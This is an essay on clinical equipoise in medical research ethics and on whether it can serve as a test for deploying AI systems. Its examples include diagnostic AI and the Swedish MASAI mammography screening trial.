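# Clinical equipoise as a test for when to deploy an AI system or keep testing it

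## What is clinical equipoise?

Clinical equipoise is a principle in the ethics of medical research. It holds that researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only while informed experts reasonably disagree, on the available evidence, about which treatment is better. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman introduced the term in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), and ethics committees use the idea to decide whether a trial may begin. The principle is part of a wider question about how much people need to know about a new treatment before they stop testing it and start using it. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face much the same question when a system looks promising but has a short record, and the principle, which doctors have debated for decades, may help them answer it.

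The rule developed around the randomised controlled trial. To find out whether a new drug works, researchers recruit patients with the same illness and randomly assign each one to receive either the drug or a comparator, which is usually the standard treatment or, where none exists, a placebo (an inert pill). They then compare the two groups on an endpoint, an outcome they chose in advance, such as survival after five years. If doctors decided who got the new drug, they might give it to their healthier patients, or to their most desperate ones, and nobody could tell afterwards how much of the difference came from the drug. Random assignment prevents this, and in a large trial it makes the groups alike in nearly everything except the treatment. *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) dates the first formal trial of this kind to 1948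 and credits it to the statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

### The doctor's dilemma

Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Evidence-based uncertainty*, describe a 55-year-old woman with bronchiectasis, a chronic disease of the airways, whose flare-ups have continued despite the standard measures. She asks her doctor about an inhaled drug that researchers are testing in a trial. She assumes that she would get the drug if she joined, but the trial assigns treatments at random. Suppose her doctor privately thinks the drug would help her. Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of, but in the trial she may well get a treatment that her doctor considers worse.

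According to Freedman, L. W. Shaw and T. C. Chalmers held in 1970 that a clinician who knows, or has good reason to believe, that one treatment in a trial is better may not ethically take part. In *Medical Experimentation* (1974), the legal scholar Charles Fried introduced the term "equipoise" for an individual investigator's genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. A doctor in equipoise may take part, since assigning treatments at random takes nothing from patients when the doctor has no better advice to give them.

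Hardly any doctor stays evenly undecided between two treatments for long. People design trials because a treatment already looks promising, so preparing one may be enough to sway the investigator, and early results can sway them further. Freedman pointed out that, statistically, the first pair of patients in a trial contributes exactly as much to the final conclusion as the last pair. A doctor who feels uneasy about enrolling patients near the end, with one treatment clearly ahead, should logically have felt uneasy after the first pair. Freedman called this version of the idea theoretical equipoise, in which the evidence for two options is exactly balanced and any new fact tips it. Even a hunch can tip it, or a graph on which two survival curves seem to separate only because of the choice of scale.

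This was a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Freedman cites a trial of breast cancer treatments that closed because too few patients enrolled. Its investigators attributed much of the shortfall to doctors who already preferred one of the treatments.

Several writers believed the problem could not be solved without loosening the doctor's duty to the patient. Paul Meier thought that most people would give up a modest expected gain so that others could learn something of value. Don Marquis wondered whether research needed an ethics that would justify conscripting patients. Others proposed relying on data monitoring boards, independent committees that alone see a trial's results as they come in, so that the doctors don't see them and stay uncertain. Freedman rejected all three ideas. He argued that very ill patients may not feel altruistic, that conscription would continue the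 practice without justifying it, and that a doctor who agrees not to look at the results is like one who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Freedman still required uncertainty, but in the expert community rather than in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when informed practitioners and researchers in the field have no consensus about which treatment is better. A doctor who favours treatment B quite strongly may still enrol patients in a trial of A against B, as long as the doctor recognises that responsible and competent colleagues favour A.

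Freedman tested this on a case in which an ethics committee asks the investigators whether they would want treatment B for their own families, and they say yes. He thought the trial remained ethical, though many people would think otherwise. He followed Fried in arguing that good medicine is a product of professional consensus. Doctors earn their licences by mastering knowledge the profession has validated, rather than by guessing well, and courts judge malpractice by what other practitioners do. So a doctor has no duty to act on a preference that would not convince informed colleagues. The doctor should still tell the patient about a decided preference and explain that other experts do not share it. A patient who trusts this doctor above the profession is free to stay out of the trial.

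Everything rests on that step, and it is possible to resist it. Someone who picks a doctor with care is presumably paying for judgment, hunches included. Freedman's reply is in effect that such a patient can decline, which protects the patient but leaves open what the doctor ought to recommend. (The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody later went further and denied that researchers owe trial participants a doctor's duty of care in the first place.)

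### The two demands

Freedman stated the rule as two formal conditions. At the start of a trial, the expert community must be in clinical equipoise about the treatments being tested. The investigators must also design the trial so that, if it succeeds, they can reasonably expect its results to end the disagreement.

The first condition rules out trials of treatments that no expert supports. Freedman's example was Laetrile, a discredited remedy whose adherents pressed for tests. The condition also rules out withholding something that experts already agree on. In 2026, for example, officials in Guinea-Bissau halted a US-funded trial of the hepatitis B vaccine. CIDRAP News reported in *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* that only half of the 14,000 babies would have received a dose at birth, and that critics called this unethical. The Association of Health Care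 Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* traces the objections largely to equipoise. But Health Policy Watch reported in *Confusion over cancellation of controversial hepatitis B trial in Guinea Bissau* that babies there were getting the vaccine only from six weeks of age anyway, so the comparison group would not have lost anything they would otherwise have had. On Freedman's definition, equipoise is still absent if experts agree that the birth dose is better, whatever the local clinics can supply.

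The second condition, which gets less attention, rules out trials in settings so artificial that no practising doctor could use the results. By the same reasoning, it rules out trials too small to persuade anybody. *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) connects the two conditions to different values. The first protects the welfare of the people in the trial, and the second ensures that the trial has some social value. A trial can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, if good evidence already shows that two drugs work equally well, a trial that assigns patients to them at random harms nobody but produces no new knowledge.

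Clinical equipoise is also a criterion for stopping a trial. It ends once the results are so strong that, in Freedman's words, "no open-minded clinician informed of the results would still favor A". This may happen well before the trial's planned end. Statisticians have developed thresholds set in advance, called stopping boundaries, to help decide when that point has been reached.

### How much disagreement is enough?

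Expert opinion seldom divides evenly, though many people take "equipoise" to mean that it must. In *At what level of collective equipoise does a clinical trial become ethical?*, Johnson, Lilford and Brazier (1991) measured how far opinion could tilt before potential participants would call a trial unethical. They described hypothetical trials to people from a broad range of UK social groups and regions. As *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases* recounts, they asked each person how much collective doubt they would accept if they were voting on an ethics committee. Half of the respondents judged a trial unethical once the split among experts went beyond 70 to 30. Beyond 80 to 20, fewer than 3 per cent thought a trial morally justifiable, and the researchers recommended 80 to 20 as the limit.

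This finding is useful because people will not join a trial they find repugnant. But it describes attitudes to imagined cases, and it cannot show that the respondents drew the line in the right place. A headcount of experts also leaves out how confident each one is.

London and colleagues imagine placing every expert on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, according to how confident each one is that the new treatment beats the standard one, and then looking at the distribution across the whole community. The welfare condition requires at least a reasonable minority on each side of 50 per cent, though they don't specify how large that minority must be. Some distributions that meet this condition make for better trials than others. If experts have already split into two camps, as they did in the 1990s over high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer, a trial is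 valuable but late, because people who have championed a treatment for years find reasons to discount bad news about it. The best time for a trial is earlier, when most experts mildly prefer the standard treatment and a few strongly favour the new one.

The most direct argument against the 50/50 reading came in August 2026, in *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), which London co-wrote. It replies to the statistician Colin Begg, who had called trials "explicitly unethical" if they shift the odds of assignment, as results come in, towards the treatment that is doing better. *Rejoinder* argues that Begg's objection assumes a standard of perfect balance that would make equipoise unworkable. If 40 per cent of experts favour a treatment, they may ethically give it to their own patients with certainty, so it cannot be unethical to give a patient in a trial some chance of receiving it.

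London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, had worked out the reasoning in more detail. Which specialist a patient sees is already partly a matter of luck, so when specialists disagree, the treatment the patient gets is partly a matter of luck too. If one doctor may give A and another may give B, then a trial may give A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, for any *p* between 0 and 1, not just one half. Under what London calls "no impermissible gambles", researchers may not include treatment C in the randomisation, however small its probability, if no reasonable group of experts would give it to the patient while A is available.

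A doctor who prescribes B believes in B, but a doctor who enrols a patient in the trial may believe in A. It isn't obvious that what is permissible for the first doctor is also permissible for the second. This follows if Freedman was right that an individual doctor's preference carries no weight when the profession is divided. The 2026 argument therefore extends Freedman's and would fail if his did.

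London also considers the objection that we could average the experts' opinions and treat everyone as the average recommends. Part of London's reply is that the average belongs to no actual expert and can lead to absurd results. Suppose one expert gives a 90 per cent chance that A is better and a 90 per cent chance that Beijing is hot today. Another gives 10 per cent to each, and both regard the two matters as unrelated. The averaged opinion gives 50 per cent to each, and the averaged probability that A is better and Beijing is hot is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. Learning that Beijing is hot therefore raises the averaged probability that A is better to 0.41 / 0.5, or 82 per cent, even though neither expert would change their opinion of A. This is odd, but perhaps not decisive, since other ways of averaging avoid it. London's practical point seems stronger. If investigators stopped a trial as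 soon as the average favoured A, the experts who favour B would have seen nothing to change their minds and would go on prescribing B.

Nobody has explained when a minority stops being reasonable. London calls this a pressing problem and adds that minorities sometimes turn out to be right. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, ethics committees in practice read the trial's protocol and the relevant literature, consult independent experts if they need to, and then judge, without taking a poll, whether expert practitioners would disagree if they all knew the evidence.

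What doctors currently do can be a poor guide to what the evidence supports. In *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials*, Nix and Weijer (2021) reviewed 48 uses of the idea in articles about COVID-19 treatments and found that 15 were incorrect. Some authors thought that equipoise disappears once a drug is in wide use, or once patients want it. Nix and Weijer argue that it persists in both cases if there is still no rigorous evidence that the drug works. They allow that evidence from outside a randomised trial can occasionally settle a question alone. For example, rabies was almost always fatal, but most patients who received Pasteur's vaccine lived.

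### An example: sixty experts against forty

Suppose an illness has two treatments, A and B. Of a hundred specialists who all know the evidence, sixty would prescribe A and forty would prescribe B, and none of them would be practising bad medicine. A patient who sees whichever specialist is available has a 60 per cent chance of getting A.

If this patient joins a trial that assigns A and B in the ratio 60 to 40, the chance of getting each treatment is the same as before. If the trial uses an even coin toss, the chance of getting A drops to 50 per cent, but the patient will still get a treatment that at least forty specialists would have chosen. Doctors can learn more from the trial, because outside it the patients of A-prescribers and B-prescribers may differ in many ways, and comparing them would settle little. The 1991 survey is consistent with this argument, since a 60 to 40 split is within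 the range that at least half of the respondents accepted.

So the first condition holds, and whether the second does depends on the size of the trial. Suppose A actually cures 70 per cent of patients and B cures 60 per cent. With 50 patients in each group, the expected difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. That result would be compatible with B being the better treatment, so the forty would have no reason to change their practice. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin shrinks to about four points. A ten-point lead would then be very hard to attribute to chance, so only the larger trial meets Freedman's second condition.

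Partway through the larger trial, A is ahead, and twenty of the forty would switch to A if they saw the results, making the split 80 to 20. Theoretical equipoise never existed here, so it offers no guidance. Under the rule of Johnson and colleagues, the trial has reached its limit. Under London's reasoning, it may continue, provided the remaining twenty have grounds their colleagues can respect, such as a worry about side effects that take years to appear. If no evidence would change those twenty clinicians' minds, they no longer count as open-minded under Freedman's test, and equipoise has ended even though clinicians still disagree.

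### Which research codes adopt the rule

Official research codes differ on whether to adopt clinical equipoise. London and colleagues note that Canada's research ethics policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, endorses it, and an earlier edition from the Interagency Advisory Panel on Research Ethics, the *TCPS*, made it the first heading in its section on clinical research. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common trial standards, does not adopt it. The difference has affected the use of placebos, because giving patients an inert pill when an effective treatment is available is hard to reconcile with equipoise. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (2004) reported that the Canadian policy and the ICH guideline diverged on when researchers may use placebos, and that the Canadian authorities had launched a national initiative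 in 2001 to work out which standard should apply.

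## Can a rule for medical trials say when to release an AI system?

Freedman wrote his rule for doctors choosing between treatments, but it converts fairly easily into a test for AI. Someone wants to release a system for a particular use, and informed experts compare it with whatever people would otherwise rely on. The test then has three parts:

- If the experts agree that the system is worse than the comparator, the developer should withhold it.
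- If they reasonably disagree about which is better, people may use the system only under conditions that are likely to settle the disagreement.
- If they agree that the system is better, whoever withholds it needs a justification.

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that can read chest X-rays at night. If experts agree that it misses more cases of pneumonia than the doctor on duty, the hospital should leave it switched off. If they disagree about which misses more, the hospital might use the system on randomly chosen nights and compare the results. If they agree that the system catches more cases, the hospital should be able to explain any decision not to use it.

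The result of the test depends on what the system is compared with. The rule against impermissible gambles still applies, so a developer can't pass by showing that the X-ray system beats its own previous version if everyone agrees that an available radiologist beats both. But availability varies by place. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, patients in the United States received intensive care that hardly existed in West Africa, and London (2020), in *Equipoise*, argues that a treatment designed for West Africa did not have to match it. By the same reasoning, the X-ray system could fail the test in a city hospital and pass it in a clinic that has no radiologist. This standard is looser than Freedman's definition, which takes no account of what local clinics can supply, and a developer could abuse it by looking for places where the alternative is no care.

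London also counts it as equipoise when experts agree that nobody has yet established which option is better, provided they don't regard either one as inferior to something else. This is probably common with new AI systems, but ignorance alone is not enough. If nobody has tested the X-ray system, experts have no grounds for saying that it isn't inferior, and the developer should test it on stored images before trying it on patients.

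### Where the test goes beyond Freedman

Freedman's rule governs how researchers assign treatments inside a trial. If experts come to agree that one treatment is better, the trial ends, but it doesn't follow that a regulator should approve that treatment or that every hospital must offer it. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, quote a definition by Baruch Brody, McCullough and Sharp that treats general use as a separate matter. Under that definition, researchers should launch a trial when a treatment shows promise but there is "insufficient evidence to justify broad use". Regulators may also want to know more than which treatment is better. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, note that regulators sometimes require more trial data on safety or longer follow-up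 even when it is unclear whether equipoise still holds.

So the claim that withholding a better system needs a justification must have another basis, and London offers a possible one. Everyone has an interest in the abilities and freedoms needed to form and pursue a plan of life, and serious illness threatens them. London argues that treating a sick person as an equal therefore requires giving that person access to established effective treatment. This creates a presumption in favour of release, but a good enough reason can override it. For example, the system might cost too much, or the hospital might lack the staff to run it safely.

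A promise to release the system later does not by itself justify withholding it now. Some researchers who run trials in whole communities have defended leaving some communities without a programme by offering it after the trial, or by introducing it in one community after another (a "stepped wedge" design). *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* objects that if it is wrong to deprive people of something, it isn't clear why it would be right to make them wait for it. A developer who widens access to an AI system in steps would face the same objection once experts agreed the system was better. Before then, the delay is easier to defend, because nobody knows whether the people waiting are missing anything.

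The rule for disputed systems is also stricter than Freedman's, which permitted trials when experts disagree but did not require them. Doctors who disagree about two licensed treatments may each keep prescribing the one they prefer for years. The test for AI would not allow this, because people could use a disputed system only in ways that produce evidence. Its closest medical precedent is the licensing of new drugs, which patients can usually get only in a trial until a regulator approves them (some companies make exceptions on compassionate grounds). The test therefore combines Freedman's ethics with a restriction from drug regulation, and someone could reasonably accept one without the other.

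### Do researchers owe participants a doctor's care?

Some bioethicists reject equipoise even in medicine. Miller and Brody argued in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003) that the ethics of research and therapy are fundamentally different, and that researchers should abandon the principle. A doctor tries to help the patient being treated, whereas a researcher studies participants to help future patients and, in Miller and Brody's view, does not owe those participants a doctor's duty of care.

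Miller and Brody develop the argument in their 2007 article. Everyone agrees that a trial needs a question whose answer nobody knows. Equipoise also requires that no participant get a treatment that experts know to be inferior, and Miller and Brody deny that this second requirement follows from the first. Suppose researchers compare a new antidepressant with a placebo. The trial meets the first requirement, because nobody knows whether the drug will do better, but it fails the second, because the placebo group goes without drugs that already work. A defender of equipoise would compare the new drug with an existing drug instead. Miller and Brody answer that depression comes and goes and many patients improve on a placebo, so if the two drugs did equally well, researchers could not tell whether both had worked or neither had.

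Miller and Brody also think equipoise gives a strange picture of medicine, because doctors in an ordinary clinic don't choose a drug by tossing a coin or give it without knowing what it is. Trials also include blood draws, lumbar punctures and biopsies that do nothing for the participant. Defenders of equipoise allow these if the knowledge is worth the risk, but they hold treatments to a stricter standard, which can produce odd results. Miller and Brody imagine two studies that each leave people with major depression untreated for six weeks. One compares a drug with a placebo, and equipoise rules it out. The other uses brain imaging to study the illness and might be allowed, although its participants run the same risk.

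They judge a trial by whether it exploits participants. The study must be worth doing, its risks must not be excessive, and participants must understand that they are joining an experiment and agree to it. This standard would loosen the test for AI. A developer could ask volunteers with mild insomnia to try a chatbot that experts expect to do worse than a human therapist, as long as the risk was small and the result was worth knowing.

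The main reply comes from Charles Weijer and Paul Miller (a different Miller), who defended the principle in *Rehabilitating Equipoise* (2003) and several later articles. They argue that researchers aren't free from a doctor's duties just because research has a different purpose, since some rules, such as those against murder and fraud, apply to very different activities. Otherwise, doctors would have to set aside their professional obligations whenever they ran trials. Weijer and Miller also add a safeguard for individuals. Even after an ethics committee has approved a trial, a doctor must keep a patient out of it if joining would be medically irresponsible and the evidence for this ought to convince the doctor's colleagues. Miller and Weijer's *Equipoise and the Duty of Care in Clinical Research* (2007) also criticises the non-exploitation view on several grounds.

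London thinks the safeguard brings back an old problem. If the profession is so divided that each camp considers the other's treatment irresponsible, a committee could approve a trial, but no doctor could enrol anyone in it. Both camps would go on treating patients as before, and nobody would find out which was right.

Applying equipoise to AI raises a more basic problem, because software engineers have no patients. Weijer and Miller may well be right that doctors keep their duties when they do research, but if equipoise rests on those duties, it does not bind the maker of a self-driving car.

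People who run trials in whole communities often have no patients either. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, which Weijer co-wrote, proposes a broader basis for requiring equipoise in these trials. It argues that people who volunteer for research contribute to a public good and trust the state to protect their interests in return. The state therefore owes them a duty of care, which ethics committees help to fulfil by checking for equipoise. This reasoning could also cover a regulator that approves a trial of an AI system, but it assumes that people have volunteered, and many of those an AI system affects have not.

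### Equal concern in place of a doctor's duty

London proposes as a foundation that research must not undermine any participant's standing as the moral and political equal of the other participants and of the community the research is meant to serve. This foundation does not depend on doctors or on volunteers' trust. If a physician and an economist ran the same study with the same risks, it would be strange to hold them to different standards.

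To apply this, London separates basic interests, which concern the general abilities and freedoms that anyone needs to pursue a plan of life, from personal interests, which come from the particular plan that someone has chosen. Researchers must remove unnecessary risks to both. If illness or injury threatens a participant's basic interests, the participant must get care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend as the best available. Some risks, such as those of a lumbar puncture, bring the participant no medical benefit. London would limit these to what society already accepts in similar kinds of public service, such as volunteer firefighting.

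This explains why researchers may give some participants a placebo in a trial for baldness or mild hay fever, even though effective treatments exist, but not in a trial for a serious infection. It also seems to solve the puzzle about the two depression studies. Major depression threatens basic interests, so neither study could go ahead unless a reasonable minority of experts would recommend six weeks without treatment. Miller and Brody could rightly object that this blocks some useful research, but it does treat the same risk in the same way.

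London's version suits AI better than the others because it applies to whoever exposes people to the risk. It also suggests where the test is worth using. A film recommendation system that is worse than the one it replaced only wastes some of its users' time, so its release doesn't need a panel of experts. The test is more useful for an X-ray system, because missing pneumonia can seriously harm patients. By London's standard, a hospital that tries out a disputed system without collecting useful data exposes its patients to unnecessary risk, however small.

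London was writing about research, however, and a company might say that its customers are not research participants. This isn't very convincing while experts still disagree about the product, because a patient whose X-ray the system misreads suffers the same harm whether the hospital calls it a study or a purchase. If anything, the purchase is worse, since there may be nobody collecting the evidence that would justify the risk.

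### People who never agreed to take part

Patients who join a trial have normally read about the risks and signed a form. AI systems can endanger people who have done neither, such as a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a self-driving car, or the victim of a fraudster who uses a general-purpose model (one released for open-ended use) to write convincing emails.

Research ethics has paid little attention to people in this position. Kimmelman (2012), in *Beyond Human Subjects*, argues that this is because the rules were a response to scandals in which scientists abused their subjects. The rules therefore treat research as a private arrangement between an investigator and a volunteer, overseen by an ethics committee. Kimmelman had already named the dangers this leaves out "bystander risks". In gene therapy trials, for example, participants can shed modified viruses and pass them to people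 around them, and a worker pricked by a contaminated needle may get misleading results from later HIV tests. Kimmelman knew of no major harm to bystanders in twenty years of these trials, though some workers had been exposed. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report, a founding statement of American research ethics, reportedly considered a principle of minimising harm to others but dropped it to keep the message simple.

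In 2016, researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help find a vaccine. The volunteers might have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquito bites. The US National Institutes of Health asked a panel chaired by the bioethicist Seema Shah whether such a trial could be ethical. According to The Hastings Center, the panel thought it could be if participants and bystanders were adequately protected, but that it was not justified at the time because it was unclear whether the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to be worth the risk.

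In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues drew on this experience to argue that existing rules deal poorly with such cases. Shah explained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook", because ethics committees are responsible only for participants. The group wanted funding agencies to watch for research that poses a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and a special panel to review that research and publish its opinion.

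Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, explains why researchers can't ask every bystander for consent. Someone who drives to work puts each pedestrian at a tiny risk of death. If the same person stays at home in an upstairs flat, the neighbour below faces a tiny risk that the floor will collapse. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both had a veto, this person could neither leave nor stay. Steel concludes that the community as a whole has to give permission for such risks. In a democracy it does this through the law, so researchers who follow the law already have permission.

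This conclusion is convenient for AI developers, perhaps too convenient. It works well for ordinary driving, which lawmakers have thought about for more than a century. But a new kind of AI system may be legal only because lawmakers have not yet considered it. Steel does accept that consulting a community can improve the quality of its permission, especially where the community's institutions work badly.

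Equipoise can protect people who have not consented, as in trials that randomise whole communities. Researchers in these trials may assign entire schools or clinics to a new programme. Often the programme changes what health workers do and affects patients only indirectly, so it isn't clear whether the patients count as research subjects. The X-ray system is similar, since a doctor uses it but the result affects the patient. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* argues that a community which gets only its usual care is not at a disadvantage as long as informed experts would disagree about which option is better. This holds whether or not anyone has consented. The non-exploitation view depends much more on consent, so it does less to protect a pedestrian who never gave it.

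The Zika panel set a stricter standard. It thought researchers should reduce the risk to bystanders to near zero, because bystanders generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes ways to do this, such as isolating participants while they are contagious. If some risk remains, public health workers can watch for infections nearby and use genetic tests to see whether they came from the trial. An AI developer could similarly confine a system to a closed site, or keep records that let investigators trace an accident back to the system.

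But a near-zero standard would be a mistake for self-driving cars. The Zika trial would have added a new risk, whereas a self-driving car usually replaces a human driver, who also endangers pedestrians. If regulators insisted on near-zero risk, they would keep the human driver on the road even if the car were safer. When one risk replaces another, it seems better to extend London's test to bystanders as well as participants. The developer should then withhold the car if experts agree that pedestrians are worse off with it than with a human driver, however much its passengers gain. The panel's standard looks more reasonable for AI systems that create new dangers for bystanders.

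### Trials that never end

The argument so far depends on a trial having a beginning and an end. Researchers have traditionally tested cancer drugs in three phases. They look for a safe dose in phase I, look for signs that the drug works in phase II, and compare it with the standard treatment in phase III. Heynemann and colleagues argue that equipoise belongs at the start of phase III, when experts can compare two well-defined options. Before then, experts know too little about the drug for their uncertainty to count as equipoise.

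Newer trial designs make equipoise harder to apply. In a "seamless" trial, researchers run phases II and III under one protocol and sometimes include the early participants' data in the final comparison, so there is no obvious point to check for equipoise. In a platform trial, they can keep adding treatments indefinitely, so these trials have been called "immortal". Meanwhile, the standard treatment outside the trial may improve, leaving the control group with outdated care. It's also unclear who should check for equipoise when researchers add a treatment, and whether to compare that treatment with all the control patients so far or only with those who enrolled at the same time.

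Heynemann and colleagues would keep equipoise for conventional trials with two fixed groups, and use other ideas alongside it elsewhere. These ideas include the non-exploitation view and a proposal by Holm, Lewis and Dal-Ré (2023) to look separately at the risk of landing in a group that people already suspect is inferior. Heynemann and colleagues also think that an ethics committee should explain its uncertainty if it approves a trial without being sure about equipoise.

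Some AI systems suit a conventional trial. A developer can freeze one version of the X-ray system and compare it with radiologists on an endpoint chosen in advance. But most AI deployment looks more like a seamless or perpetual trial. Developers release a system while they are still testing it, learn from how people use it, and replace it with a new version. The comparator also changes as rival systems improve and doctors adapt to working with AI.

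The test can still work under these conditions, but someone has to reapply it to each substantially new version, much as Heynemann and colleagues suggest that ethics committees recheck equipoise for each new treatment in a platform trial. This may be difficult if versions change quickly. Suppose experts are still arguing about version three of the X-ray system when the developer replaces it with version five. The trial of version three can no longer settle whether hospitals should use the version they now have. The system will not meet the condition for using it while experts disagree unless the developer slows down or can show that evidence about one version applies to the next.

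## How much evidence settles that a medical AI does better, and for whom?

Developers usually begin by testing a medical AI system on scans or records from patients whose diagnosis is already known. They have the system and a few doctors classify the same cases, then compare the mistakes. Many systems have matched or beaten doctors on these tests. Such a result doesn't end equipoise, because experts can accept it and still reasonably disagree about whether patients would be better off with the system.

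### Why stored cases are not enough

*Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) summarises the complaints about studies that compare AI systems with doctors. The doctors usually see only an image, whereas in a clinic they could also talk to the patient and look up earlier results. Typically only about four doctors take part. The results also don't always hold up. In 2017 an AI system seemed to diagnose childhood cataracts better than doctors, but in a randomised trial two years later it was less accurate than senior consultants.

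An AI system can score well because its test cases were easy. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) examines systems that help fertility clinics choose which embryo to transfer. One scored 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the embryos in the test were in such poor condition that an embryologist would have discarded them. The hard part of the job is choosing among several embryos that all look healthy. Afnan and colleagues found it very difficult to tell whether equipoise existed for these systems. To judge that, experts would need to know whether a clinic would use the AI for every embryo or only for doubtful ones, and whether the embryologist would always follow its choice.

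Studies of mammogram reading show a similar pattern. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI scored 0.87 on the same measure and radiologists 0.81 in studies where the radiologists read a set of images for research. When researchers instead used radiologists' original decisions about consecutive women in screening programmes, the AI did about as well as the radiologists.

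Even a fair test of diagnostic accuracy relies on a surrogate endpoint, because what patients care about is their health. Genin and Grote give the example of AI systems that point out polyps during a colonoscopy. Doctors who use them find more small polyps, but it is debatable how much removing these helps prevent bowel cancer, and further procedures can harm the patient. Surrogates have misled doctors before. In the most famous case, the CAST trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

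Doctors may also respond to a tool in ways that no test on stored cases can predict. Genin and Grote describe an experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with help from an AI system. The less experienced ones benefited considerably, and often accepted the AI's answer even when they had been very confident in their own. The experienced ones gained little, and when the AI changed their minds about a diagnosis they had been confident in, the new one tended to be wrong. So how useful a tool looks in a hospital could depend heavily on how experienced its doctors are.

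How well a system works also depends on a clinic's equipment. When Google tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in eleven Thai clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because the lighting had been too poor. The clinics asked the patients whose images were rejected to come back another day. A silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its answers, can reveal this kind of fault but not how doctors will behave once they see the answers.

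For these reasons, Genin and Grote want randomised trials in which doctors use the system with real patients. These trials can also be flawed. In one, researchers gave the comparison group a sham system that highlighted bubbles and faeces as if they might be polyps, so that the doctors wouldn't know whether they were getting real help. Genin and Grote object that this compared AI assistance with sabotage. They also warn that doctors may try harder when they feel they are competing with a machine, and recommend trials long enough for the novelty to wear off. In *Randomised controlled trials in medical AI* (2022), Grote later argued that adjusting trials to suit AI raises ethical problems about equipoise, informed consent and fairness.

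### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening so far is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), run within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, as European guidelines recommend. This catches some cancers that a single reader would miss, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have too few radiologists.

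*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms with the highest scores, but a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

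Before the trial, the evidence came from stored cases, and it was reasonable to worry that single reading would miss cancers. The ethics authority did not require written consent, but women could opt out, and 127 of the first 80,160 did.

The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and a programme that misses fewer tumours should have fewer of them. The rate is a surrogate for deaths, but a much better one than the number of cancers detected, because finding harmless tumours doesn't lower it.

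MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than a set margin worse than the old one. Researchers use such trials when the new method has some other advantage, in this case saving radiologists' time. The margin was 20 per cent. At the rate later seen in the control group, that would allow about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Deciding how many late diagnoses are acceptable in exchange for halving the reading work is partly a value judgement, and radiologists have no special authority to make it.

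The researchers planned an early safety analysis once 80,000 women had enrolled. They expected to detect about 5 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, and they could have halted the trial if the AI group had only 3. The AI group had 6.1 and the control group had 5.1, so the trial continued. Lång and colleagues therefore called the procedure safe. That was a fair reading of their criterion, but the criterion covered only a large drop in detection.

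Two later papers reported on everyone in the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered the cancers found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covered the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
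|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Its rate of interval cancers was also 12 per cent lower, which some reports presented as a benefit of AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), for instance, said that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The data don't support that claim, because the difference was 11 women out of more than 100,000, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Since 18 per cent is just within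 the trial's margin of 20, the data narrowly support the claim it was designed to test, that AI doesn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than that margin.

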